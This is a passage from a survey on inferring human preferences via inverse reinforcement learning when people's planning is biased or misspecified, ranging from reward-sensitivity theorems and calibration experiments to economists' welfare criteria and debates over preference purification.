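None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong assumptions about what actions lead to (the dynamics). Suppose a person with a discount of 0.9 per step can take 6 now or wait two steps for a prize worth 10. They wait, because the prize is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 to them now. An observer who knows the immediate amounts but assumes a discount of 0.5 multiplies the prize's value by 0.25, and so concludes that it must be worth more than 24. On another day the person takes 15 now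 instead of waiting for the prize. This is consistent with the observer's assumption, under which it implies only that the prize is worth less than 60. An assistant that used any value between 24 and 60 with the correct discount would make the person wait for the prize when 15 was on offer. Skalse and Abate find this sensitivity surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor rather arbitrarily.

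Restricting the possible reward functions usually does not help. Skalse and Abate show that their positive results carry over almost unchanged if, for instance, rewards depend only on states and actions. One exception is when the observer knows that the person gets a reward from exactly one transition. The discount factor then no longer affects which policies are optimal, so assuming the wrong one may do no harm. This replaces an assumption about how people plan with an assumption about what they want.

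### How much damage a wrong model does

These theorems only classify errors as harmless or harmful. Using a discount factor of 0.90 in place of 0.91 counts as a failure, although Skalse and Abate presume that the effects would be small and leave the question to later work. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) measures the size of the error in the inferred reward. It uses the parameters θ* for the true reward and θ̃ for the inferred reward. It measures error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model gives every action the right probability and grows as its predictions get worse.

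Their negative result is that an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce a very large error in the reward. For any task with continuous actions, any set of observations and any error size ε, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by less than ε, but for whom

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² > ½ · (the largest possible squared distance)

In their illustration, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. A high θ means they like high numbers, and a low θ means they like low ones. The observer sees a single choice, say 0.9, and infers a high θ. But suppose people with a θ below 0.001 are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick numbers in a tiny window around 0.9. If the window is narrow enough, they still hardly ever pick a number in it, so the model is almost exactly right about their choices overall, but it badly underestimates how likely they were to make the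 choice the observer saw.

Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because the construction places the bias exactly on the observed actions. They prove a more hopeful result for people whose choices respond smoothly to their rewards:

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · average KL divergence

The constant c measures how strongly the probability of an action depends on θ. The condition, strong log-concavity, roughly means that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate becomes more rewarding. Most people would behave this way, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which the condition fails. They warn that a designer who relies on the bound when the condition does not hold could unknowingly make catastrophic errors.

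The bound is also less reassuring than it looks. Hong and colleagues derive a version for a wrong discount factor, in which the divergence is at most

2 · |A| · R_max · |γ̃ − γ*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)]

Here |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, and γ̃ and γ* are the assumed and true discount factors. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95, the bound is 800. A model that guessed uniformly at random among five actions would have a divergence of at most ln 5, or about 1.6. The formula shows that the error grows at most in proportion to the mistake in the discount factor, but it gives no useful limit in a case like this.

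Their experiments are better evidence that small errors usually do little harm. In three grid worlds with a goal, a smaller reward on the way and some lava, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually as simulated people became more short-sighted or more overconfident about their control. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing a game where they had to land a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed good piloting would tend to misplace the pad. The estimate of the pad's position improved as the researchers moved the assumed model from near-optimal piloting towards a network that imitated the real players.

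In all these tasks the unknown reward was a single number, which the researchers knew because they had set the tasks. They also assumed that the correct human model would identify the reward uniquely, which sets aside the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised. They measured error in the reward's parameters rather than in an assistant's performance, because a small difference in parameters could always lead to a large difference in results in some new environment.

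*Human irrationality* reports much worse results for a model that misses the bias entirely. In one set of simulations, an observer had to find a person's reward function among 64 candidates and was scored by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true candidate. Lower scores are better. If all 64 are equally likely at first, an observer who learns nothing scores ln 64, or about 4.2. An observer who becomes confident in a wrong candidate and gives the true one a probability of only 1 in 1,000 scores about 6.9. Assuming Boltzmann rationality when people had a systematic bias could lead to this kind of confident mistake, leaving the observer worse off than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept the prior.

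A difference in measures can explain the apparent conflict between this result and the experiment of Shah and colleagues, where the network that assumed Boltzmann rationality still earned about 80% of the available reward. An observer that is sure of the wrong reward function can still send an assistant to the right square, so its false certainty increases log loss without necessarily reducing the share of reward collected.

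In many of the simulations, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did an observer who modelled short-sighted people as discounting steeply when they actually planned only a few steps ahead. These results favour specifying a plausible bias and fitting it roughly, as long as the designer knows which type of bias to specify. Like Shah and colleagues, the researchers tested this only on simulated people, whose true rewards they knew.

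### People who are still learning

All these models treat a person's planner as fixed, but people improve with practice and find out what they like by trying things. Someone who watches a horror film, a western and a musical before settling on thrillers did not choose horror first because they liked it best. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what an observer can infer from such a person's choices without seeing how much the person enjoyed each one.

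Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two assumptions about how the person learns. A no-regret learner may make any mistakes, provided that the average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks to zero over time. An observer can easily learn what such a person likes best by guessing at each step that it is whatever they chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is then at most 1 more than the person's own. But the observer cannot count on learning anything else. Someone who picks thrillers every evening may like all films equally or may hate everything except thrillers, and either way is a perfect no-regret learner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any method of estimating the whole reward function will fail for some no-regret learner, with an error that does not shrink however long the observer watches.

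The alternative is to assume that the person follows the Boltzmann formula, using estimates of the rewards that become accurate over time. The observer can then recover the whole reward function, up to a constant, from how often the person chooses each option:

R(a) = (1/β) · [log p(a) − average of log p over all options] + constant

Here β is the noise level, called α in earlier formulas, and is unrelated to present bias; p(a) is the share of choices that went to option a. If someone watches thrillers 60% of the time, westerns 30% and musicals 10%, and β is 1, then thrillers are worth ln 2 ≈ 0.69 more than westerns, and westerns are worth ln 3 ≈ 1.10 more than musicals. The guarantee is weaker for options the person rarely chooses, because the bound on the error grows as the smallest probability shrinks.

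The extra information comes from the evenings when the person did not watch a thriller. Under the Boltzmann assumption, an observer can infer how much worse each alternative is for the person from how often they choose it. The no-regret assumption doesn't allow this inference, because those evenings could be experiments, slips or anything else. This weaker assumption is more likely to be true of real people, but it identifies only their favourite, so an assistant relying on it would not know what to choose when the favourite is unavailable.

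The formula also requires the observer to know β. If β is constant, assuming the wrong positive value only rescales the rewards, which is harmless. But if β varies with the person's attention, as in Xing's model, an observer who assumes it is constant will exaggerate how much the person cares about the decisions that got more attention.

Both assumptions also imply that mistakes fade with experience. That is reasonable for someone exploring films or learning to land a spacecraft. (Hong and colleagues simulated half-trained pilots and found that the error in the inferred reward again grew gradually.) It is much less reasonable for a bias that practice does not correct. A man who has smoked every day for thirty years and regrets it has had plenty of time to learn, so an observer who makes either assumption will conclude that he likes smoking best.

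## Can tasks with known goals show which biases people have?

An observer who sees someone rest cannot tell whether the person likes resting. But if the observer already knows that the person prefers rest to work, seeing them rest rules out two of the four possible planners, "choose the less preferred action" and "always work", because both would have made the person work. The remaining two are "choose the preferred action" and "always rest". If the person then works on a day when the observer knows they would rather work, only "choose the preferred action" remains.

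In a calibration task, the observer takes the person's goal as known and reads any departure from the best action as bias. In the formula π = D(w, r), the observer knows the behaviour π and the world model w in every task. In a calibration task the observer also knows the reward function r, and so can learn something about the planner D. The observer then assumes that the same D applies in tasks where r is unknown, and uses it to infer r from behaviour. Shah and colleagues did this by training their network on 7,000 grids with known rewards and then inferring the rewards for 1,000 others.

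The work and rest example also shows why calibration tasks need more than one goal. If a person prefers rest in every task, then no matter how often they rest, the observer cannot rule out a planner that would make them rest even if they preferred work.

### Tennis serves and failing memories

Professional tennis is a good example with real people. A server can aim to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body, and almost certainly wants to win. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that researchers can therefore assume a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise, and use the serves to infer what the server believes about each direction.

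*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) uses serves recorded by the Match Charting Project to test a prediction from game theory. The theory predicts that if server and receiver are both playing as well as they can against each other, the server has the same chance of winning the game with every serving strategy. If one direction worked better, the server would use it more, and the receiver would adjust until the advantage disappeared. Anderson and colleagues rejected this prediction. They also calculated the best serving strategy and found that it would significantly raise most elite servers' chance of winning.

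The calculation reveals a mistake only because the goal is fixed. Someone who serves to the left too often might enjoy serving there. If the server only wants to win, the same serves suggest that the server overestimates how well serving to the left works.

Even with the goal fixed, the serves do not determine the server's beliefs without further assumptions. Suppose a game had ten possible scores and the server chose among three directions. The choices at each score give two independent proportions (the third follows from the other two), so the data contain 20 numbers. But the server may have a different belief about each direction at each score, so there are 30 beliefs to estimate. A researcher could reduce the 30 to three by assuming, for example, that the server expects a given direction to work equally well at every score. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*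 notes that Anderson and colleagues also had to restrict the form of the beliefs, and it describes their restrictions as reasonable. The researcher must also assume that the errors come from beliefs, since a server could aim left out of habit.

Forgetting is another bias that researchers have tried to infer from behaviour. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, simulated people with imperfect memories walking through a T-shaped maze. Each walker sees an object in a room at the bottom and has to turn into the matching arm at the top. If the walker's memory of the object changes on the way, the walker acts sensibly on the false memory. From fewer than 100 steps, their program accurately estimated how quickly the walker's memory decayed, while also tracking what the walker believed at each moment.

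Zhu and colleagues assume that walkers want to reach the matching arm and, before watching anyone, calculate how walkers with different memory limits would act. They also assume that the observer knows the maze and the general form of the forgetting, so only the memory limit and what the walker remembers are unknown. Under these assumptions, a walker who turns the wrong way four times in ten must have a poor memory. If the goal were also unknown, the walker might instead have a perfect memory and sometimes prefer the other arm.

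### Measuring noise against an assigned goal

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) used calibration tasks to measure how noisy people's choices are. They gave a person a known reward function, found the value of α in the Boltzmann formula that best fitted the person's choices, and used that α to infer other reward functions. Suppose two routes differ by 2 points under the known reward function, and a person picks the better one 73% of the time. The log-odds of that choice are 1, so α is ½. Many researchers skip this step and set α to 1 or another convenient value.

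Setting α too high is worse than setting it too low. The person in this example picks the worse route 27% of the time. An observer who assumed an α of 5 would expect that mistake about once in 22,000 choices, so a single mistake would convince the observer that the person wanted something else. An observer who sets α too low only draws weaker conclusions. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a low α when no good estimate is available.

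In simulations, fitting α often helped even when the simulated person had a systematic bias that the Boltzmann formula cannot represent. One simulated person was both short-sighted and too focused on the most intense moments of an experience. Ghosal and colleagues measured regret on a scale where 0 is the best possible plan and 1 is no better than acting at random. For this person, regret was 0.37 ± 0.12 for plans based on the default α of 1, 0.11 ± 0.08 for plans based on the fitted α, and 0.05 ± 0.10 for plans based on exact knowledge of the biases.

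Ghosal and colleagues then tested the method on seven people. Each person steered a marker across a 10×10 grid of coloured tiles while the screen showed how many points each colour was worth. Reaching the far corner earned a bonus of 250 points. The marker moved six times a second and kept sliding in its last direction if the player pressed nothing, so mistakes were easy to make. The participants also compared pairs of routes, with no time limit and a count of the steps spent on each colour. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. For each person, the researchers held out each reward function in turn, fitted α on the other four and inferred the fifth as if they did not know it, which made 35 trials in total.

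Fitting α gave significantly better results than the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not for comparisons (p = 0.34), in which participants chose almost perfectly. The evidence was strongest when the system chose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison (p = 0.0001), because a system that has measured both noise levels can pick the more reliable kind of answer. However, each participant's five trials are not independent, and if the tests treated them as independent, these p-values are too low.

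The study shows that a designer can measure noise instead of guessing at it. But α measures only how erratic someone is, so fitting it does not help with a systematic bias like that of the smoker who smokes nine days out of ten.

### Does the person accept the goal?

A calibration task assumes that the designer knows what the person is trying to do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives chess as an example of a known reward function, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. But a parent who wants their child to win will make bad moves on purpose. If the parent chooses worse moves more often than better ones, the best-fitting α is 0, because Ghosal and colleagues do not allow negative values, and the observer will treat all the parent's choices as random. A more flexible model, such as a neural network, would do worse. It could learn that the parent reliably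 picks what they like least, and if the parent later chose coffee over tea, it would infer that they wanted tea.

The designer can look for evidence of whether the parent accepted the game's goal, for example by having the parent play a stranger. If the bad moves disappear, the parent probably knows how to play and was being kind to the child. The games do not prove this, because a parent whose mind wanders when playing with children would produce the same results. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, no further games could prove it either. Other evidence can help, such as what the parent says about the game. Whether the parent accepted the goal is therefore a factual question that the designer can investigate but cannot settle from the moves alone.

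Payment can give people a reason to accept an assigned goal, but Ghosal and colleagues paid participants for their time, not their scores. The rate was $20 an hour, with a minimum of $15, for a study meant to take about 45 minutes. The seven participants received $105 in total, or $15 each, so they earned nothing extra for a good score and lost nothing by hurrying. Someone who wanted to leave early would have looked noisier than they were. However, participants had unlimited practice and could see their score during each demonstration, which may have been enough to make them try.

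Paying people by score would make them more likely to accept the assigned goal, but some would still find the money trivial. Payment could also change the behaviour the designer wants to measure, since people may concentrate harder when money is at stake than in everyday life. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes an experimenter can "incept" a reward function into a person's head. They write that this may be difficult in some settings, although a similar approach had worked in a driving simulator.

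### Does the bias carry over to other tasks?

A designer can test whether a bias carries over between tasks with known goals by holding some of the tasks back. Ghosal and colleagues estimated α from four reward functions and tested it on a fifth. If that α had been no use for the fifth, the result would have counted against the assumption that people are equally noisy whatever the goal.

Their simulations show how that can happen. For short-sighted people, the best-fitting α was nearly the same whatever reward function they had. For people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes, α varied more across reward functions, and fitting it gave no improvement over the default. When people were extremely short-sighted, the observer could not tell which reward function was right, even though α barely varied and the fit was good, because every candidate explained the behaviour about equally well.

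The seven participants' behavior is also some evidence that biases depend on the situation. They were error-prone when steering the marker with the arrow keys and almost perfect when comparing routes, although the grid and the goals were the same. A designer who estimated their noise from their steering and assumed the same noise in their comparisons would have trusted the comparisons too little.

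Holding tasks back cannot show whether a bias carries over from assigned goals to goals people choose themselves. The fifth reward function was also assigned, and participants read it off a screen and pursued it in the same grid during the same session. To check whether the bias carries over to tasks where the goal is unknown, the designer would have to know the goal in those tasks, and then would not need the calibration.

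A mistake at this step can change what an assistant does. Suppose a designer measures a present bias of β = 0.8 on a dull computer task, and the person later puts off a phone call whose unpleasantness would be 10 today. If β is also 0.8 for phone calls, the delay implies only that the unpleasantness tomorrow is below 12.5, because 0.8 × 12.5 = 10. It could be between 10 and 12.5, and then pushing the person to call today would help. If the person has no present bias about phone calls, the unpleasantness tomorrow must be below 10, and pushing them to call today would make them worse off. Reddinger's results with certain and risky outcomes give a designer some reason to expect β to differ between tasks.

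### Are the chosen tasks representative?

Calibration will miss even a bias that never changes if none of the tasks brings it out. In the grid study, a demonstration could last at most 25 steps, or about four seconds at six steps a second, which is far too short to reveal procrastination or the planning fallacy. A designer who calibrated on this grid would learn how well people steer under time pressure but would have no evidence about how they plan a month's work.

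Having to know the goal also limits which tasks researchers can use. Goals are easiest to fix in advance when a task has a score, as with games, tests and routes on a map. Choosing a career or deciding whether to quit smoking has no such score, yet these are decisions in which a designer would most like to know people's biases. They also tend to be less familiar, slower and more important than scored laboratory tasks.

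A designer can partly check whether a bias carries over to other tasks by varying the calibration tasks. If the bias stays the same as the stakes rise, the delays lengthen and the task becomes less familiar, the designer has more reason to expect it in tasks somewhat beyond that range. If it changes steadily with the length of the delay, the designer can model the change. But the designer can't sample some tasks, because nobody can fix their goals in advance without already having settled what the person wants.

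### When the observer does not know what the options offer

Calibration also requires the observer to know what the person's actions lead to. Anderson and colleagues knew this because match records show who won. *From Observation to Intervention* considers an observer who knows the user's goal and sees every choice, but not its outcome.

The user repeatedly picks from several options, each of which either succeeds or fails, and wants as many successes as possible. A user with a fixed perceptual bias misreads some outcomes. They see a real success as a success with probability u, and a real failure as a success with probability v. If an option really succeeds with probability μ, it therefore appears to succeed with probability

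ν = u · μ + v · (1 − μ)

Suppose two options succeed with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, and the user recognises every success (u = 1) but mistakes 40% of failures for successes (v = 0.4). The first option appears to succeed with probability 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the second with probability 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.52. An unbiased user whose options actually succeed with probabilities 0.7 and 0.52 would see successes at the same rates. If both users start with the same beliefs and choose in the same way, every sequence of choices is equally likely from either, so an observer who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the user is biased will still think so after any number of choices.

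Both users in this example do better with the first option, so an assistant that recommended it would be right either way. But an assistant that assumed the user was unbiased could overestimate that option's success rate as 0.7 and reject an alternative it knew had a success rate of 0.6. Other biases reverse the order of the options. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, the same two options appear to succeed with probabilities 0.55 and 0.70, so the user will come to favour the worse one, and their choices will look just like those of an unbiased user who has found the better option.

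The researchers confirmed the result in simulations. They simulated 10,000 biased and 10,000 unbiased users and trained standard classifiers to tell them apart from up to 800 choices per user. The classifiers were right 50% of the time, as was the best possible decision rule. An observer who could also see the outcomes of the choices learned which users were biased. The problem therefore comes from not seeing the outcomes, and a designer who can record them avoids it.

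### Forcing failures to reveal a bias

An observer may be able to control an option without knowing what it offers. The researchers considered an observer who can make an option fail, regardless of what it would otherwise have done, and then watches whether the user gives up on it.

This test is for confirmation bias, in which a user who expects an option to succeed tends to see its failures as successes. In 1,824 of 4,000 runs of one simulation, biased users got stuck on an option that succeeded half the time, although another succeeded 80% of the time. An observer who saw only their choices would naturally mistake the bias for a preference.

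Suppose a user is as confident in an option as someone who has seen it succeed five times and fail once, and so expects it to succeed 5/6 of the time. The observer then forces 16 failures in a row. An unbiased user has now counted five successes and 17 failures, expects a success rate of 5/22 (about 23%), and will probably switch to something else. A user who mistakes every failure for a success has counted 21 successes and one failure, expects a success rate of 21/22 (about 95%), and will almost certainly stay.

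In simulations with this starting point, 16 forced failures were enough to classify 95% of users correctly when the observer also chose which option the user tried. When users chose freely and the observer intervened only if they picked the option under test, the same accuracy took 27 rounds. Unbiased users then faced only about 10 forced failures on average, because they soon gave up on the option. The theory guarantees the result only after 260 rounds.

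However, these users had an extreme bias. In the main simulation, they noticed only about three failures in 10,000 at the start. When the researchers weakened the bias so that users noticed about 8% of failures at first, both versions of the test still worked. At about 11%, the version that dictated the choices reached the target within 600 rounds, but the gentler version did not. The researchers did not test any people, but they had a small language model, Qwen3-4B, play the user and report what had happened. It reported more failures as successes when it had been more confident, but never more than about 35% of them, which is a much weaker bias than the test could detect in the simulations.

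An observer may learn nothing about a fixed perceptual bias from forced failures. Consider a user who overlooks half of their successes but recognises every failure (u = 0.5, v = 0). If two options succeed with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, this user sees them succeed with probabilities 0.25 and 0.1. An unbiased user whose options really succeed at those lower rates behaves identically, and forced failures do not separate the two because both users see them as failures. Forcing *successes* ought to separate them, since only the biased user would overlook half of them, but the paper does not examine this. With v = 0.4, as in the earlier example, forced failures do separate the two users, because the biased user sees 40% of them as successes and the unbiased user sees none as successes. The researchers prove this but do not work out how many failures an observer would need.

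The observer also needs to know a lot in advance. The proof assumes that users want successes, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and choose by Thompson sampling, which means drawing a plausible success rate for each option at random and picking the option with the highest. The observer must know how confident the user is in each option when the test begins, and the user must already be confident in the option under test. The user must also have either no bias or a bias of the assumed form and strength. A user who keeps choosing a failing option out of habit, or because they enjoy it for some other reason, would look biased. The researchers list habits, risk preferences and changing goals among the explanations their model leaves out.

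An intervention can therefore reduce uncertainty about the planner, but only among the planners the designer has thought to include. The researchers also consider even 16 consecutive failures far too disruptive for real interactions, and argue that nobody should be allowed to fabricate outcomes. They would restrict tests to low-stakes settings where people have agreed to take part and can verify the evidence they receive. Such tests could show how people respond to minor failures, but a designer would still have to assume that they respond to serious ones in the same way.

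## Who decides which behaviour counts as an error?

Suppose a designer has measured everything perfectly and knows that a person has a β of 0.7 and a δ of 1, and that a task takes 10 units of effort today or 12 tomorrow. This is the procrastinator from the earlier example, who planned yesterday to do the task today and now wants to wait. Doing it today leaves the person better off by 2 if both days count equally, but worse off by 1.6 if tomorrow's effort is weighted by 0.7, as the person weights it today. Both calculations use the same facts, so a better estimate of β cannot help the designer choose between them.

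Economists have to decide which behaviour counts as an error whenever they ask whether a policy makes people better off. They used to answer by looking at what people choose, but that fails when the same person chooses differently on different days. They have proposed several rules, called welfare criteria, for such cases. An AI designer who wants to correct people's biases needs a similar rule.

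### Yesterday's plan or today's choice

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, argue for the long-run criterion, which evaluates the options as the person would have from an earlier date. This means setting β to 1, which removes the extra weight on the present, and keeping δ, which reflects the person's ordinary impatience. Under this criterion, the assistant should get the procrastinator to start today.

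An example that O'Donoghue and Rabin gave in 1999 shows the appeal of this rule. People can do seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 or eight hours on April 15. Asked on February 1, virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, but when April 1 comes, most would put the work off, adding an hour that looks like a pure waste from a distance.

O'Donoghue and Rabin acknowledge that economists have not agreed on a criterion. The early literature used a Pareto criterion, which ranks one outcome above another only if the person prefers it at every date. It gives no answer in the two-day case, because the person's preferences yesterday and today conflict. But O'Donoghue and Rabin say the two criteria often lead to the same conclusion.

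The two criteria disagree over a single delay with a modest cost, but they can agree over a longer delay. Suppose the cost is 10 on the first day, 12 on the second, 15 on the third and 20 on the fourth, which is the deadline. A naive person with β = 0.7 waits on the first day, as before. They wait again on the second day (0.7 × 15 = 10.5 is less than 12) and on the third (0.7 × 20 = 14 is less than 15), and finish at a cost of 20. On the first day they would have valued that outcome at −14, which is worse than the −10 from starting at once. The day before, they would have preferred starting at once by an even larger margin, and on later days they would be glad to have finished the task. An assistant that got this person to start on the first day would therefore satisfy both criteria.

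One argument for the long-run criterion is that it matches what a person wants most of the time. On every day before the task, the person wants to do it on the first possible day, and they want to wait only when that day arrives. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, object that there are several ways to count. Counting dates favours the plan, but people may decide on the spot more often than they plan, so counting decisions could favour what they want in the moment.

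They also object that people can choose best in an unusual situation. Someone might judge their needs most accurately when those needs are immediate and concrete. If a patient decides weeks ahead to go without an anaesthetic but changes their mind in the dentist's chair, the second decision is not obviously a mistake.

Asking the person which of their two choices should count does not settle the matter, because they have to answer at some particular time. If they answer before the day of the task, they do so from the same distance as when they made the plan, and Bernheim and Rangel point out that one choice made from a distance cannot objectively establish that another is the better guide. Someone could also ask for a choice about that choice, and so on, with no natural place to stop.

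### Respecting every choice unless the person had the facts wrong

Bernheim and Rangel propose to respect both the plan and the choice in the moment. They describe a choice situation by a set of options X and an *ancillary condition* d, which is a feature of the setting that may affect the choice but that the analyst does not consider relevant to the person's welfare. The time of the decision and the order of a list are examples. The analyst then selects a collection G of situations whose choices count. In their notation:

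x P* y if, in every situation (X, d) in G that offers both x and y, the person does not choose y

Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, x is better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available. They prove that this rule never produces a cycle, such as ranking x above y, y above z and z above x. They also prove that no other rule that always respects people's choices can make more comparisons.

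The procrastinator chose the first day yesterday and chooses the second day today, so neither option is better under this rule. Bernheim and Rangel would rather leave such cases undecided than overrule one of the person's choices. An assistant still has to push or stay silent, and the rule gives it no reason to prefer either.

The rule can leave a great many cases undecided. Bernheim and Rangel work out what it implies for sophisticated people with present bias who choose between streams of rewards, where the lowest possible reward is zero. Stream x is better than stream y exactly when W(x) > U(y). U is the usual quasi-hyperbolic formula, which applies β once, while W applies it again for each further day of delay:

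W = u₁ + βδu₂ + (βδ)²u₃ + …

W applies β repeatedly because the rule considers every possible way of arranging the person's decisions, including one that offers a slightly smaller but earlier reward each day. In that case, a sophisticated person expects to give in the next day, so they take the smaller reward now.

With a β of 0.95 and a δ close to 1, a reward thirty days away counts as 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, of its value, so it has to be about 4.7 times as large as a reward today before the rule ranks it higher. With a delay of a year, it has to be more than 100 million times as large. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that the rule may be useful for short-term procrastination but not for retirement saving.

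Bernheim and Rangel therefore suggest removing some choices from G, starting with those in which the person misunderstood the options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. This doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice that a person makes while misperceiving the options and that contradicts what they choose when they perceive the options correctly. The error is in what the person believed about the options, not in how they chose given that belief. Evidence of a mistake can come from something other than the person's choices, such as a simple test of what they knew.

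This definition treats the procrastinators differently. On the first day of the four-day case, the naive person wrongly believes that they will do the task on the second day. This false belief gives an analyst grounds to disregard the decision to wait. In the two-day case, a person who waits must do the task tomorrow because of the deadline. They know it will cost 12 and still prefer to wait. They are not mistaken about the facts, so both of their choices remain in G.

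Evidence can show whether someone knew the facts, so this part of the proposal relies less on value judgements than the long-run criterion does. But Bernheim and Rangel add that analysts should consider impairments that prevent people from carrying out the course of action they desire. A supporter of the long-run criterion could call the pull of immediate rewards such an impairment. To decide whether it is one, the analyst has to know which course of action the person desires, which was the original question.

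In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argued that repeated drug use makes the brain's system for forecasting rewards malfunction near cues the user associates with the drug. They concluded that analysts should disregard choices made near those cues and rely on choices made elsewhere, such as advance commitments. If they are right about the brain, analysts have a reason to side with the regretful smoker's plans even if they don't favour plans in general. That reason doesn't apply to someone who puts off a tax return, unless that person's forecasts are also faulty.

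The analyst also decides what counts as an ancillary condition. If the analyst treated "doing the task tomorrow, chosen today" and "doing the task tomorrow, chosen yesterday" as different options, the procrastinator's choices would not contradict each other. Bernheim and Rangel reject this approach because anyone choosing on the person's behalf could then get no guidance from the person's own choices. They accept that analysts may draw the line between options and conditions in different places.

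Another of their proposals counts only decisions that a person makes all at once, not in stages. When someone spreads their spending over a lifetime, the best plan under this rule is the one they would choose at the first moment. If the first period is short, this nearly matches the long-run criterion. But the result depends on which moment the analyst treats as the first. The rule does not resolve the two-day case either, because the person can make each of the conflicting choices all at once.

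### Is there a rational person underneath?

Both the long-run criterion and the search for mistakes can suggest that a person has consistent wants and that bias distorts how they act on them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, see no good reason to believe in such wants. They use "preference purification" to mean treating inconsistent choices as errors and reconstructing what the person would have chosen without error. In their view, economists who do this picture a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, but do not explain how this inner agent reasons or why its preferences should be consistent.

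One example is an experiment with coffee mugs by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Others were given the mug and then decided whether to sell it back for the same sums. The median value of the mug was $3.12 in the first group and $7.12 in the second, although both groups could leave with the same things. The difference looks irrational because the wording of an offer is hardly a reason to value a mug twice as much. But that does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Both could be wrong, or there may be no right value.

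In another experiment, Read and van Leeuwen had workers choose a free snack, such as an apple or a Mars bar, for delivery a week later. Workers were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. The time of day someone orders is a poor reason to want a different snack next week. Again, the inconsistency does not show whether the apple or the Mars bar is the mistake.

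Some economists correct for bias much as a designer would after learning a planner. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. They propose fitting a model with parameters for how the patient distorts probabilities and how strongly the patient dislikes losses. The doctor then sets those parameters to the values required by a standard theory of rational choice and chooses the treatment the corrected model recommends. In IRL terms, the doctor learns D and r from π = D(w, r), replaces D with a rational planner, and keeps r. The criticism by Infante and colleagues therefore applies to bias learning too, because the formula assumes that r exists and is separate from the patient's psychology, and a good fit does not show that either is true.

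Infante and colleagues challenge the natural answer that r is what the person would want with full information, perfect reasoning and complete self-control. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has all of these but is otherwise just like Joe, an ordinary man who is more likely to take a cream cake if it stands at the front of the cafeteria counter. Unlimited intelligence would not obviously make SuperReasoner's choice independent of the cake's position, because Joe need not have reasoned badly when he noticed the cake and fancied it.

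Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clear mistakes. Energy companies sometimes sell the same product under different tariffs, and consumers often fail to pick the cheapest, though they would presumably rather pay less. This mistake is easy to identify because prices rank the tariffs regardless of anyone's state of mind. Apples and Mars bars have no such ranking, so a designer can correct a navigation error with more confidence than a choice of food.

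The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose defence of purification Infante and colleagues discuss, answers that preferences are more like judgements than feelings. In his view, preferring one thing to another means ranking it higher after considering everything one thinks relevant, and people can make mistakes in such judgements. If Joe would not consider the position of a cake relevant, a ranking that depends on it is faulty by his own standard. This is a good reason for Joe not to choose differently when the cake moves, but it doesn't settle whether he should have the cake.

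Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Beck argues that purification can make sense as a matter of structural rationality, without an inner rational agent. A designer could then use consistency as a standard for improving preferences without claiming to have discovered consistent preferences the person already had. But consistency alone would not determine a price for the mug, because a person could consistently value it at $3, $5 or $7.

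Sunstein and Thaler argue that it is incoherent to object to all paternalism. Whoever runs a cafeteria has to put the cake somewhere, and every arrangement of the counter influences what people eat. An assistant is in the same position when it decides whether to remind someone about a task. Even if the critics are right that no true preference exists, the designer still needs a rule for such cases, but can no longer justify it as what the person really wanted.

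### The same choice in inverse reinforcement learning

In *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, Peysakhovich (2018) builds a welfare criterion into an IRL method. He divides a person into system 1, which is fast and automatic, and system 2, which is slow and deliberate. Each has its own reward function and discount factor, and system 2 can override system 1 but incurs a penalty for doing so.

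In his example, a person on a diet chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie. System 1 gives the donut 1 and the kale 0, while system 2 gives the donut −1 and the kale 1. The person chooses the action a with the highest value of

r₂(a) − ψ · [r₁(a*) − r₁(a)]

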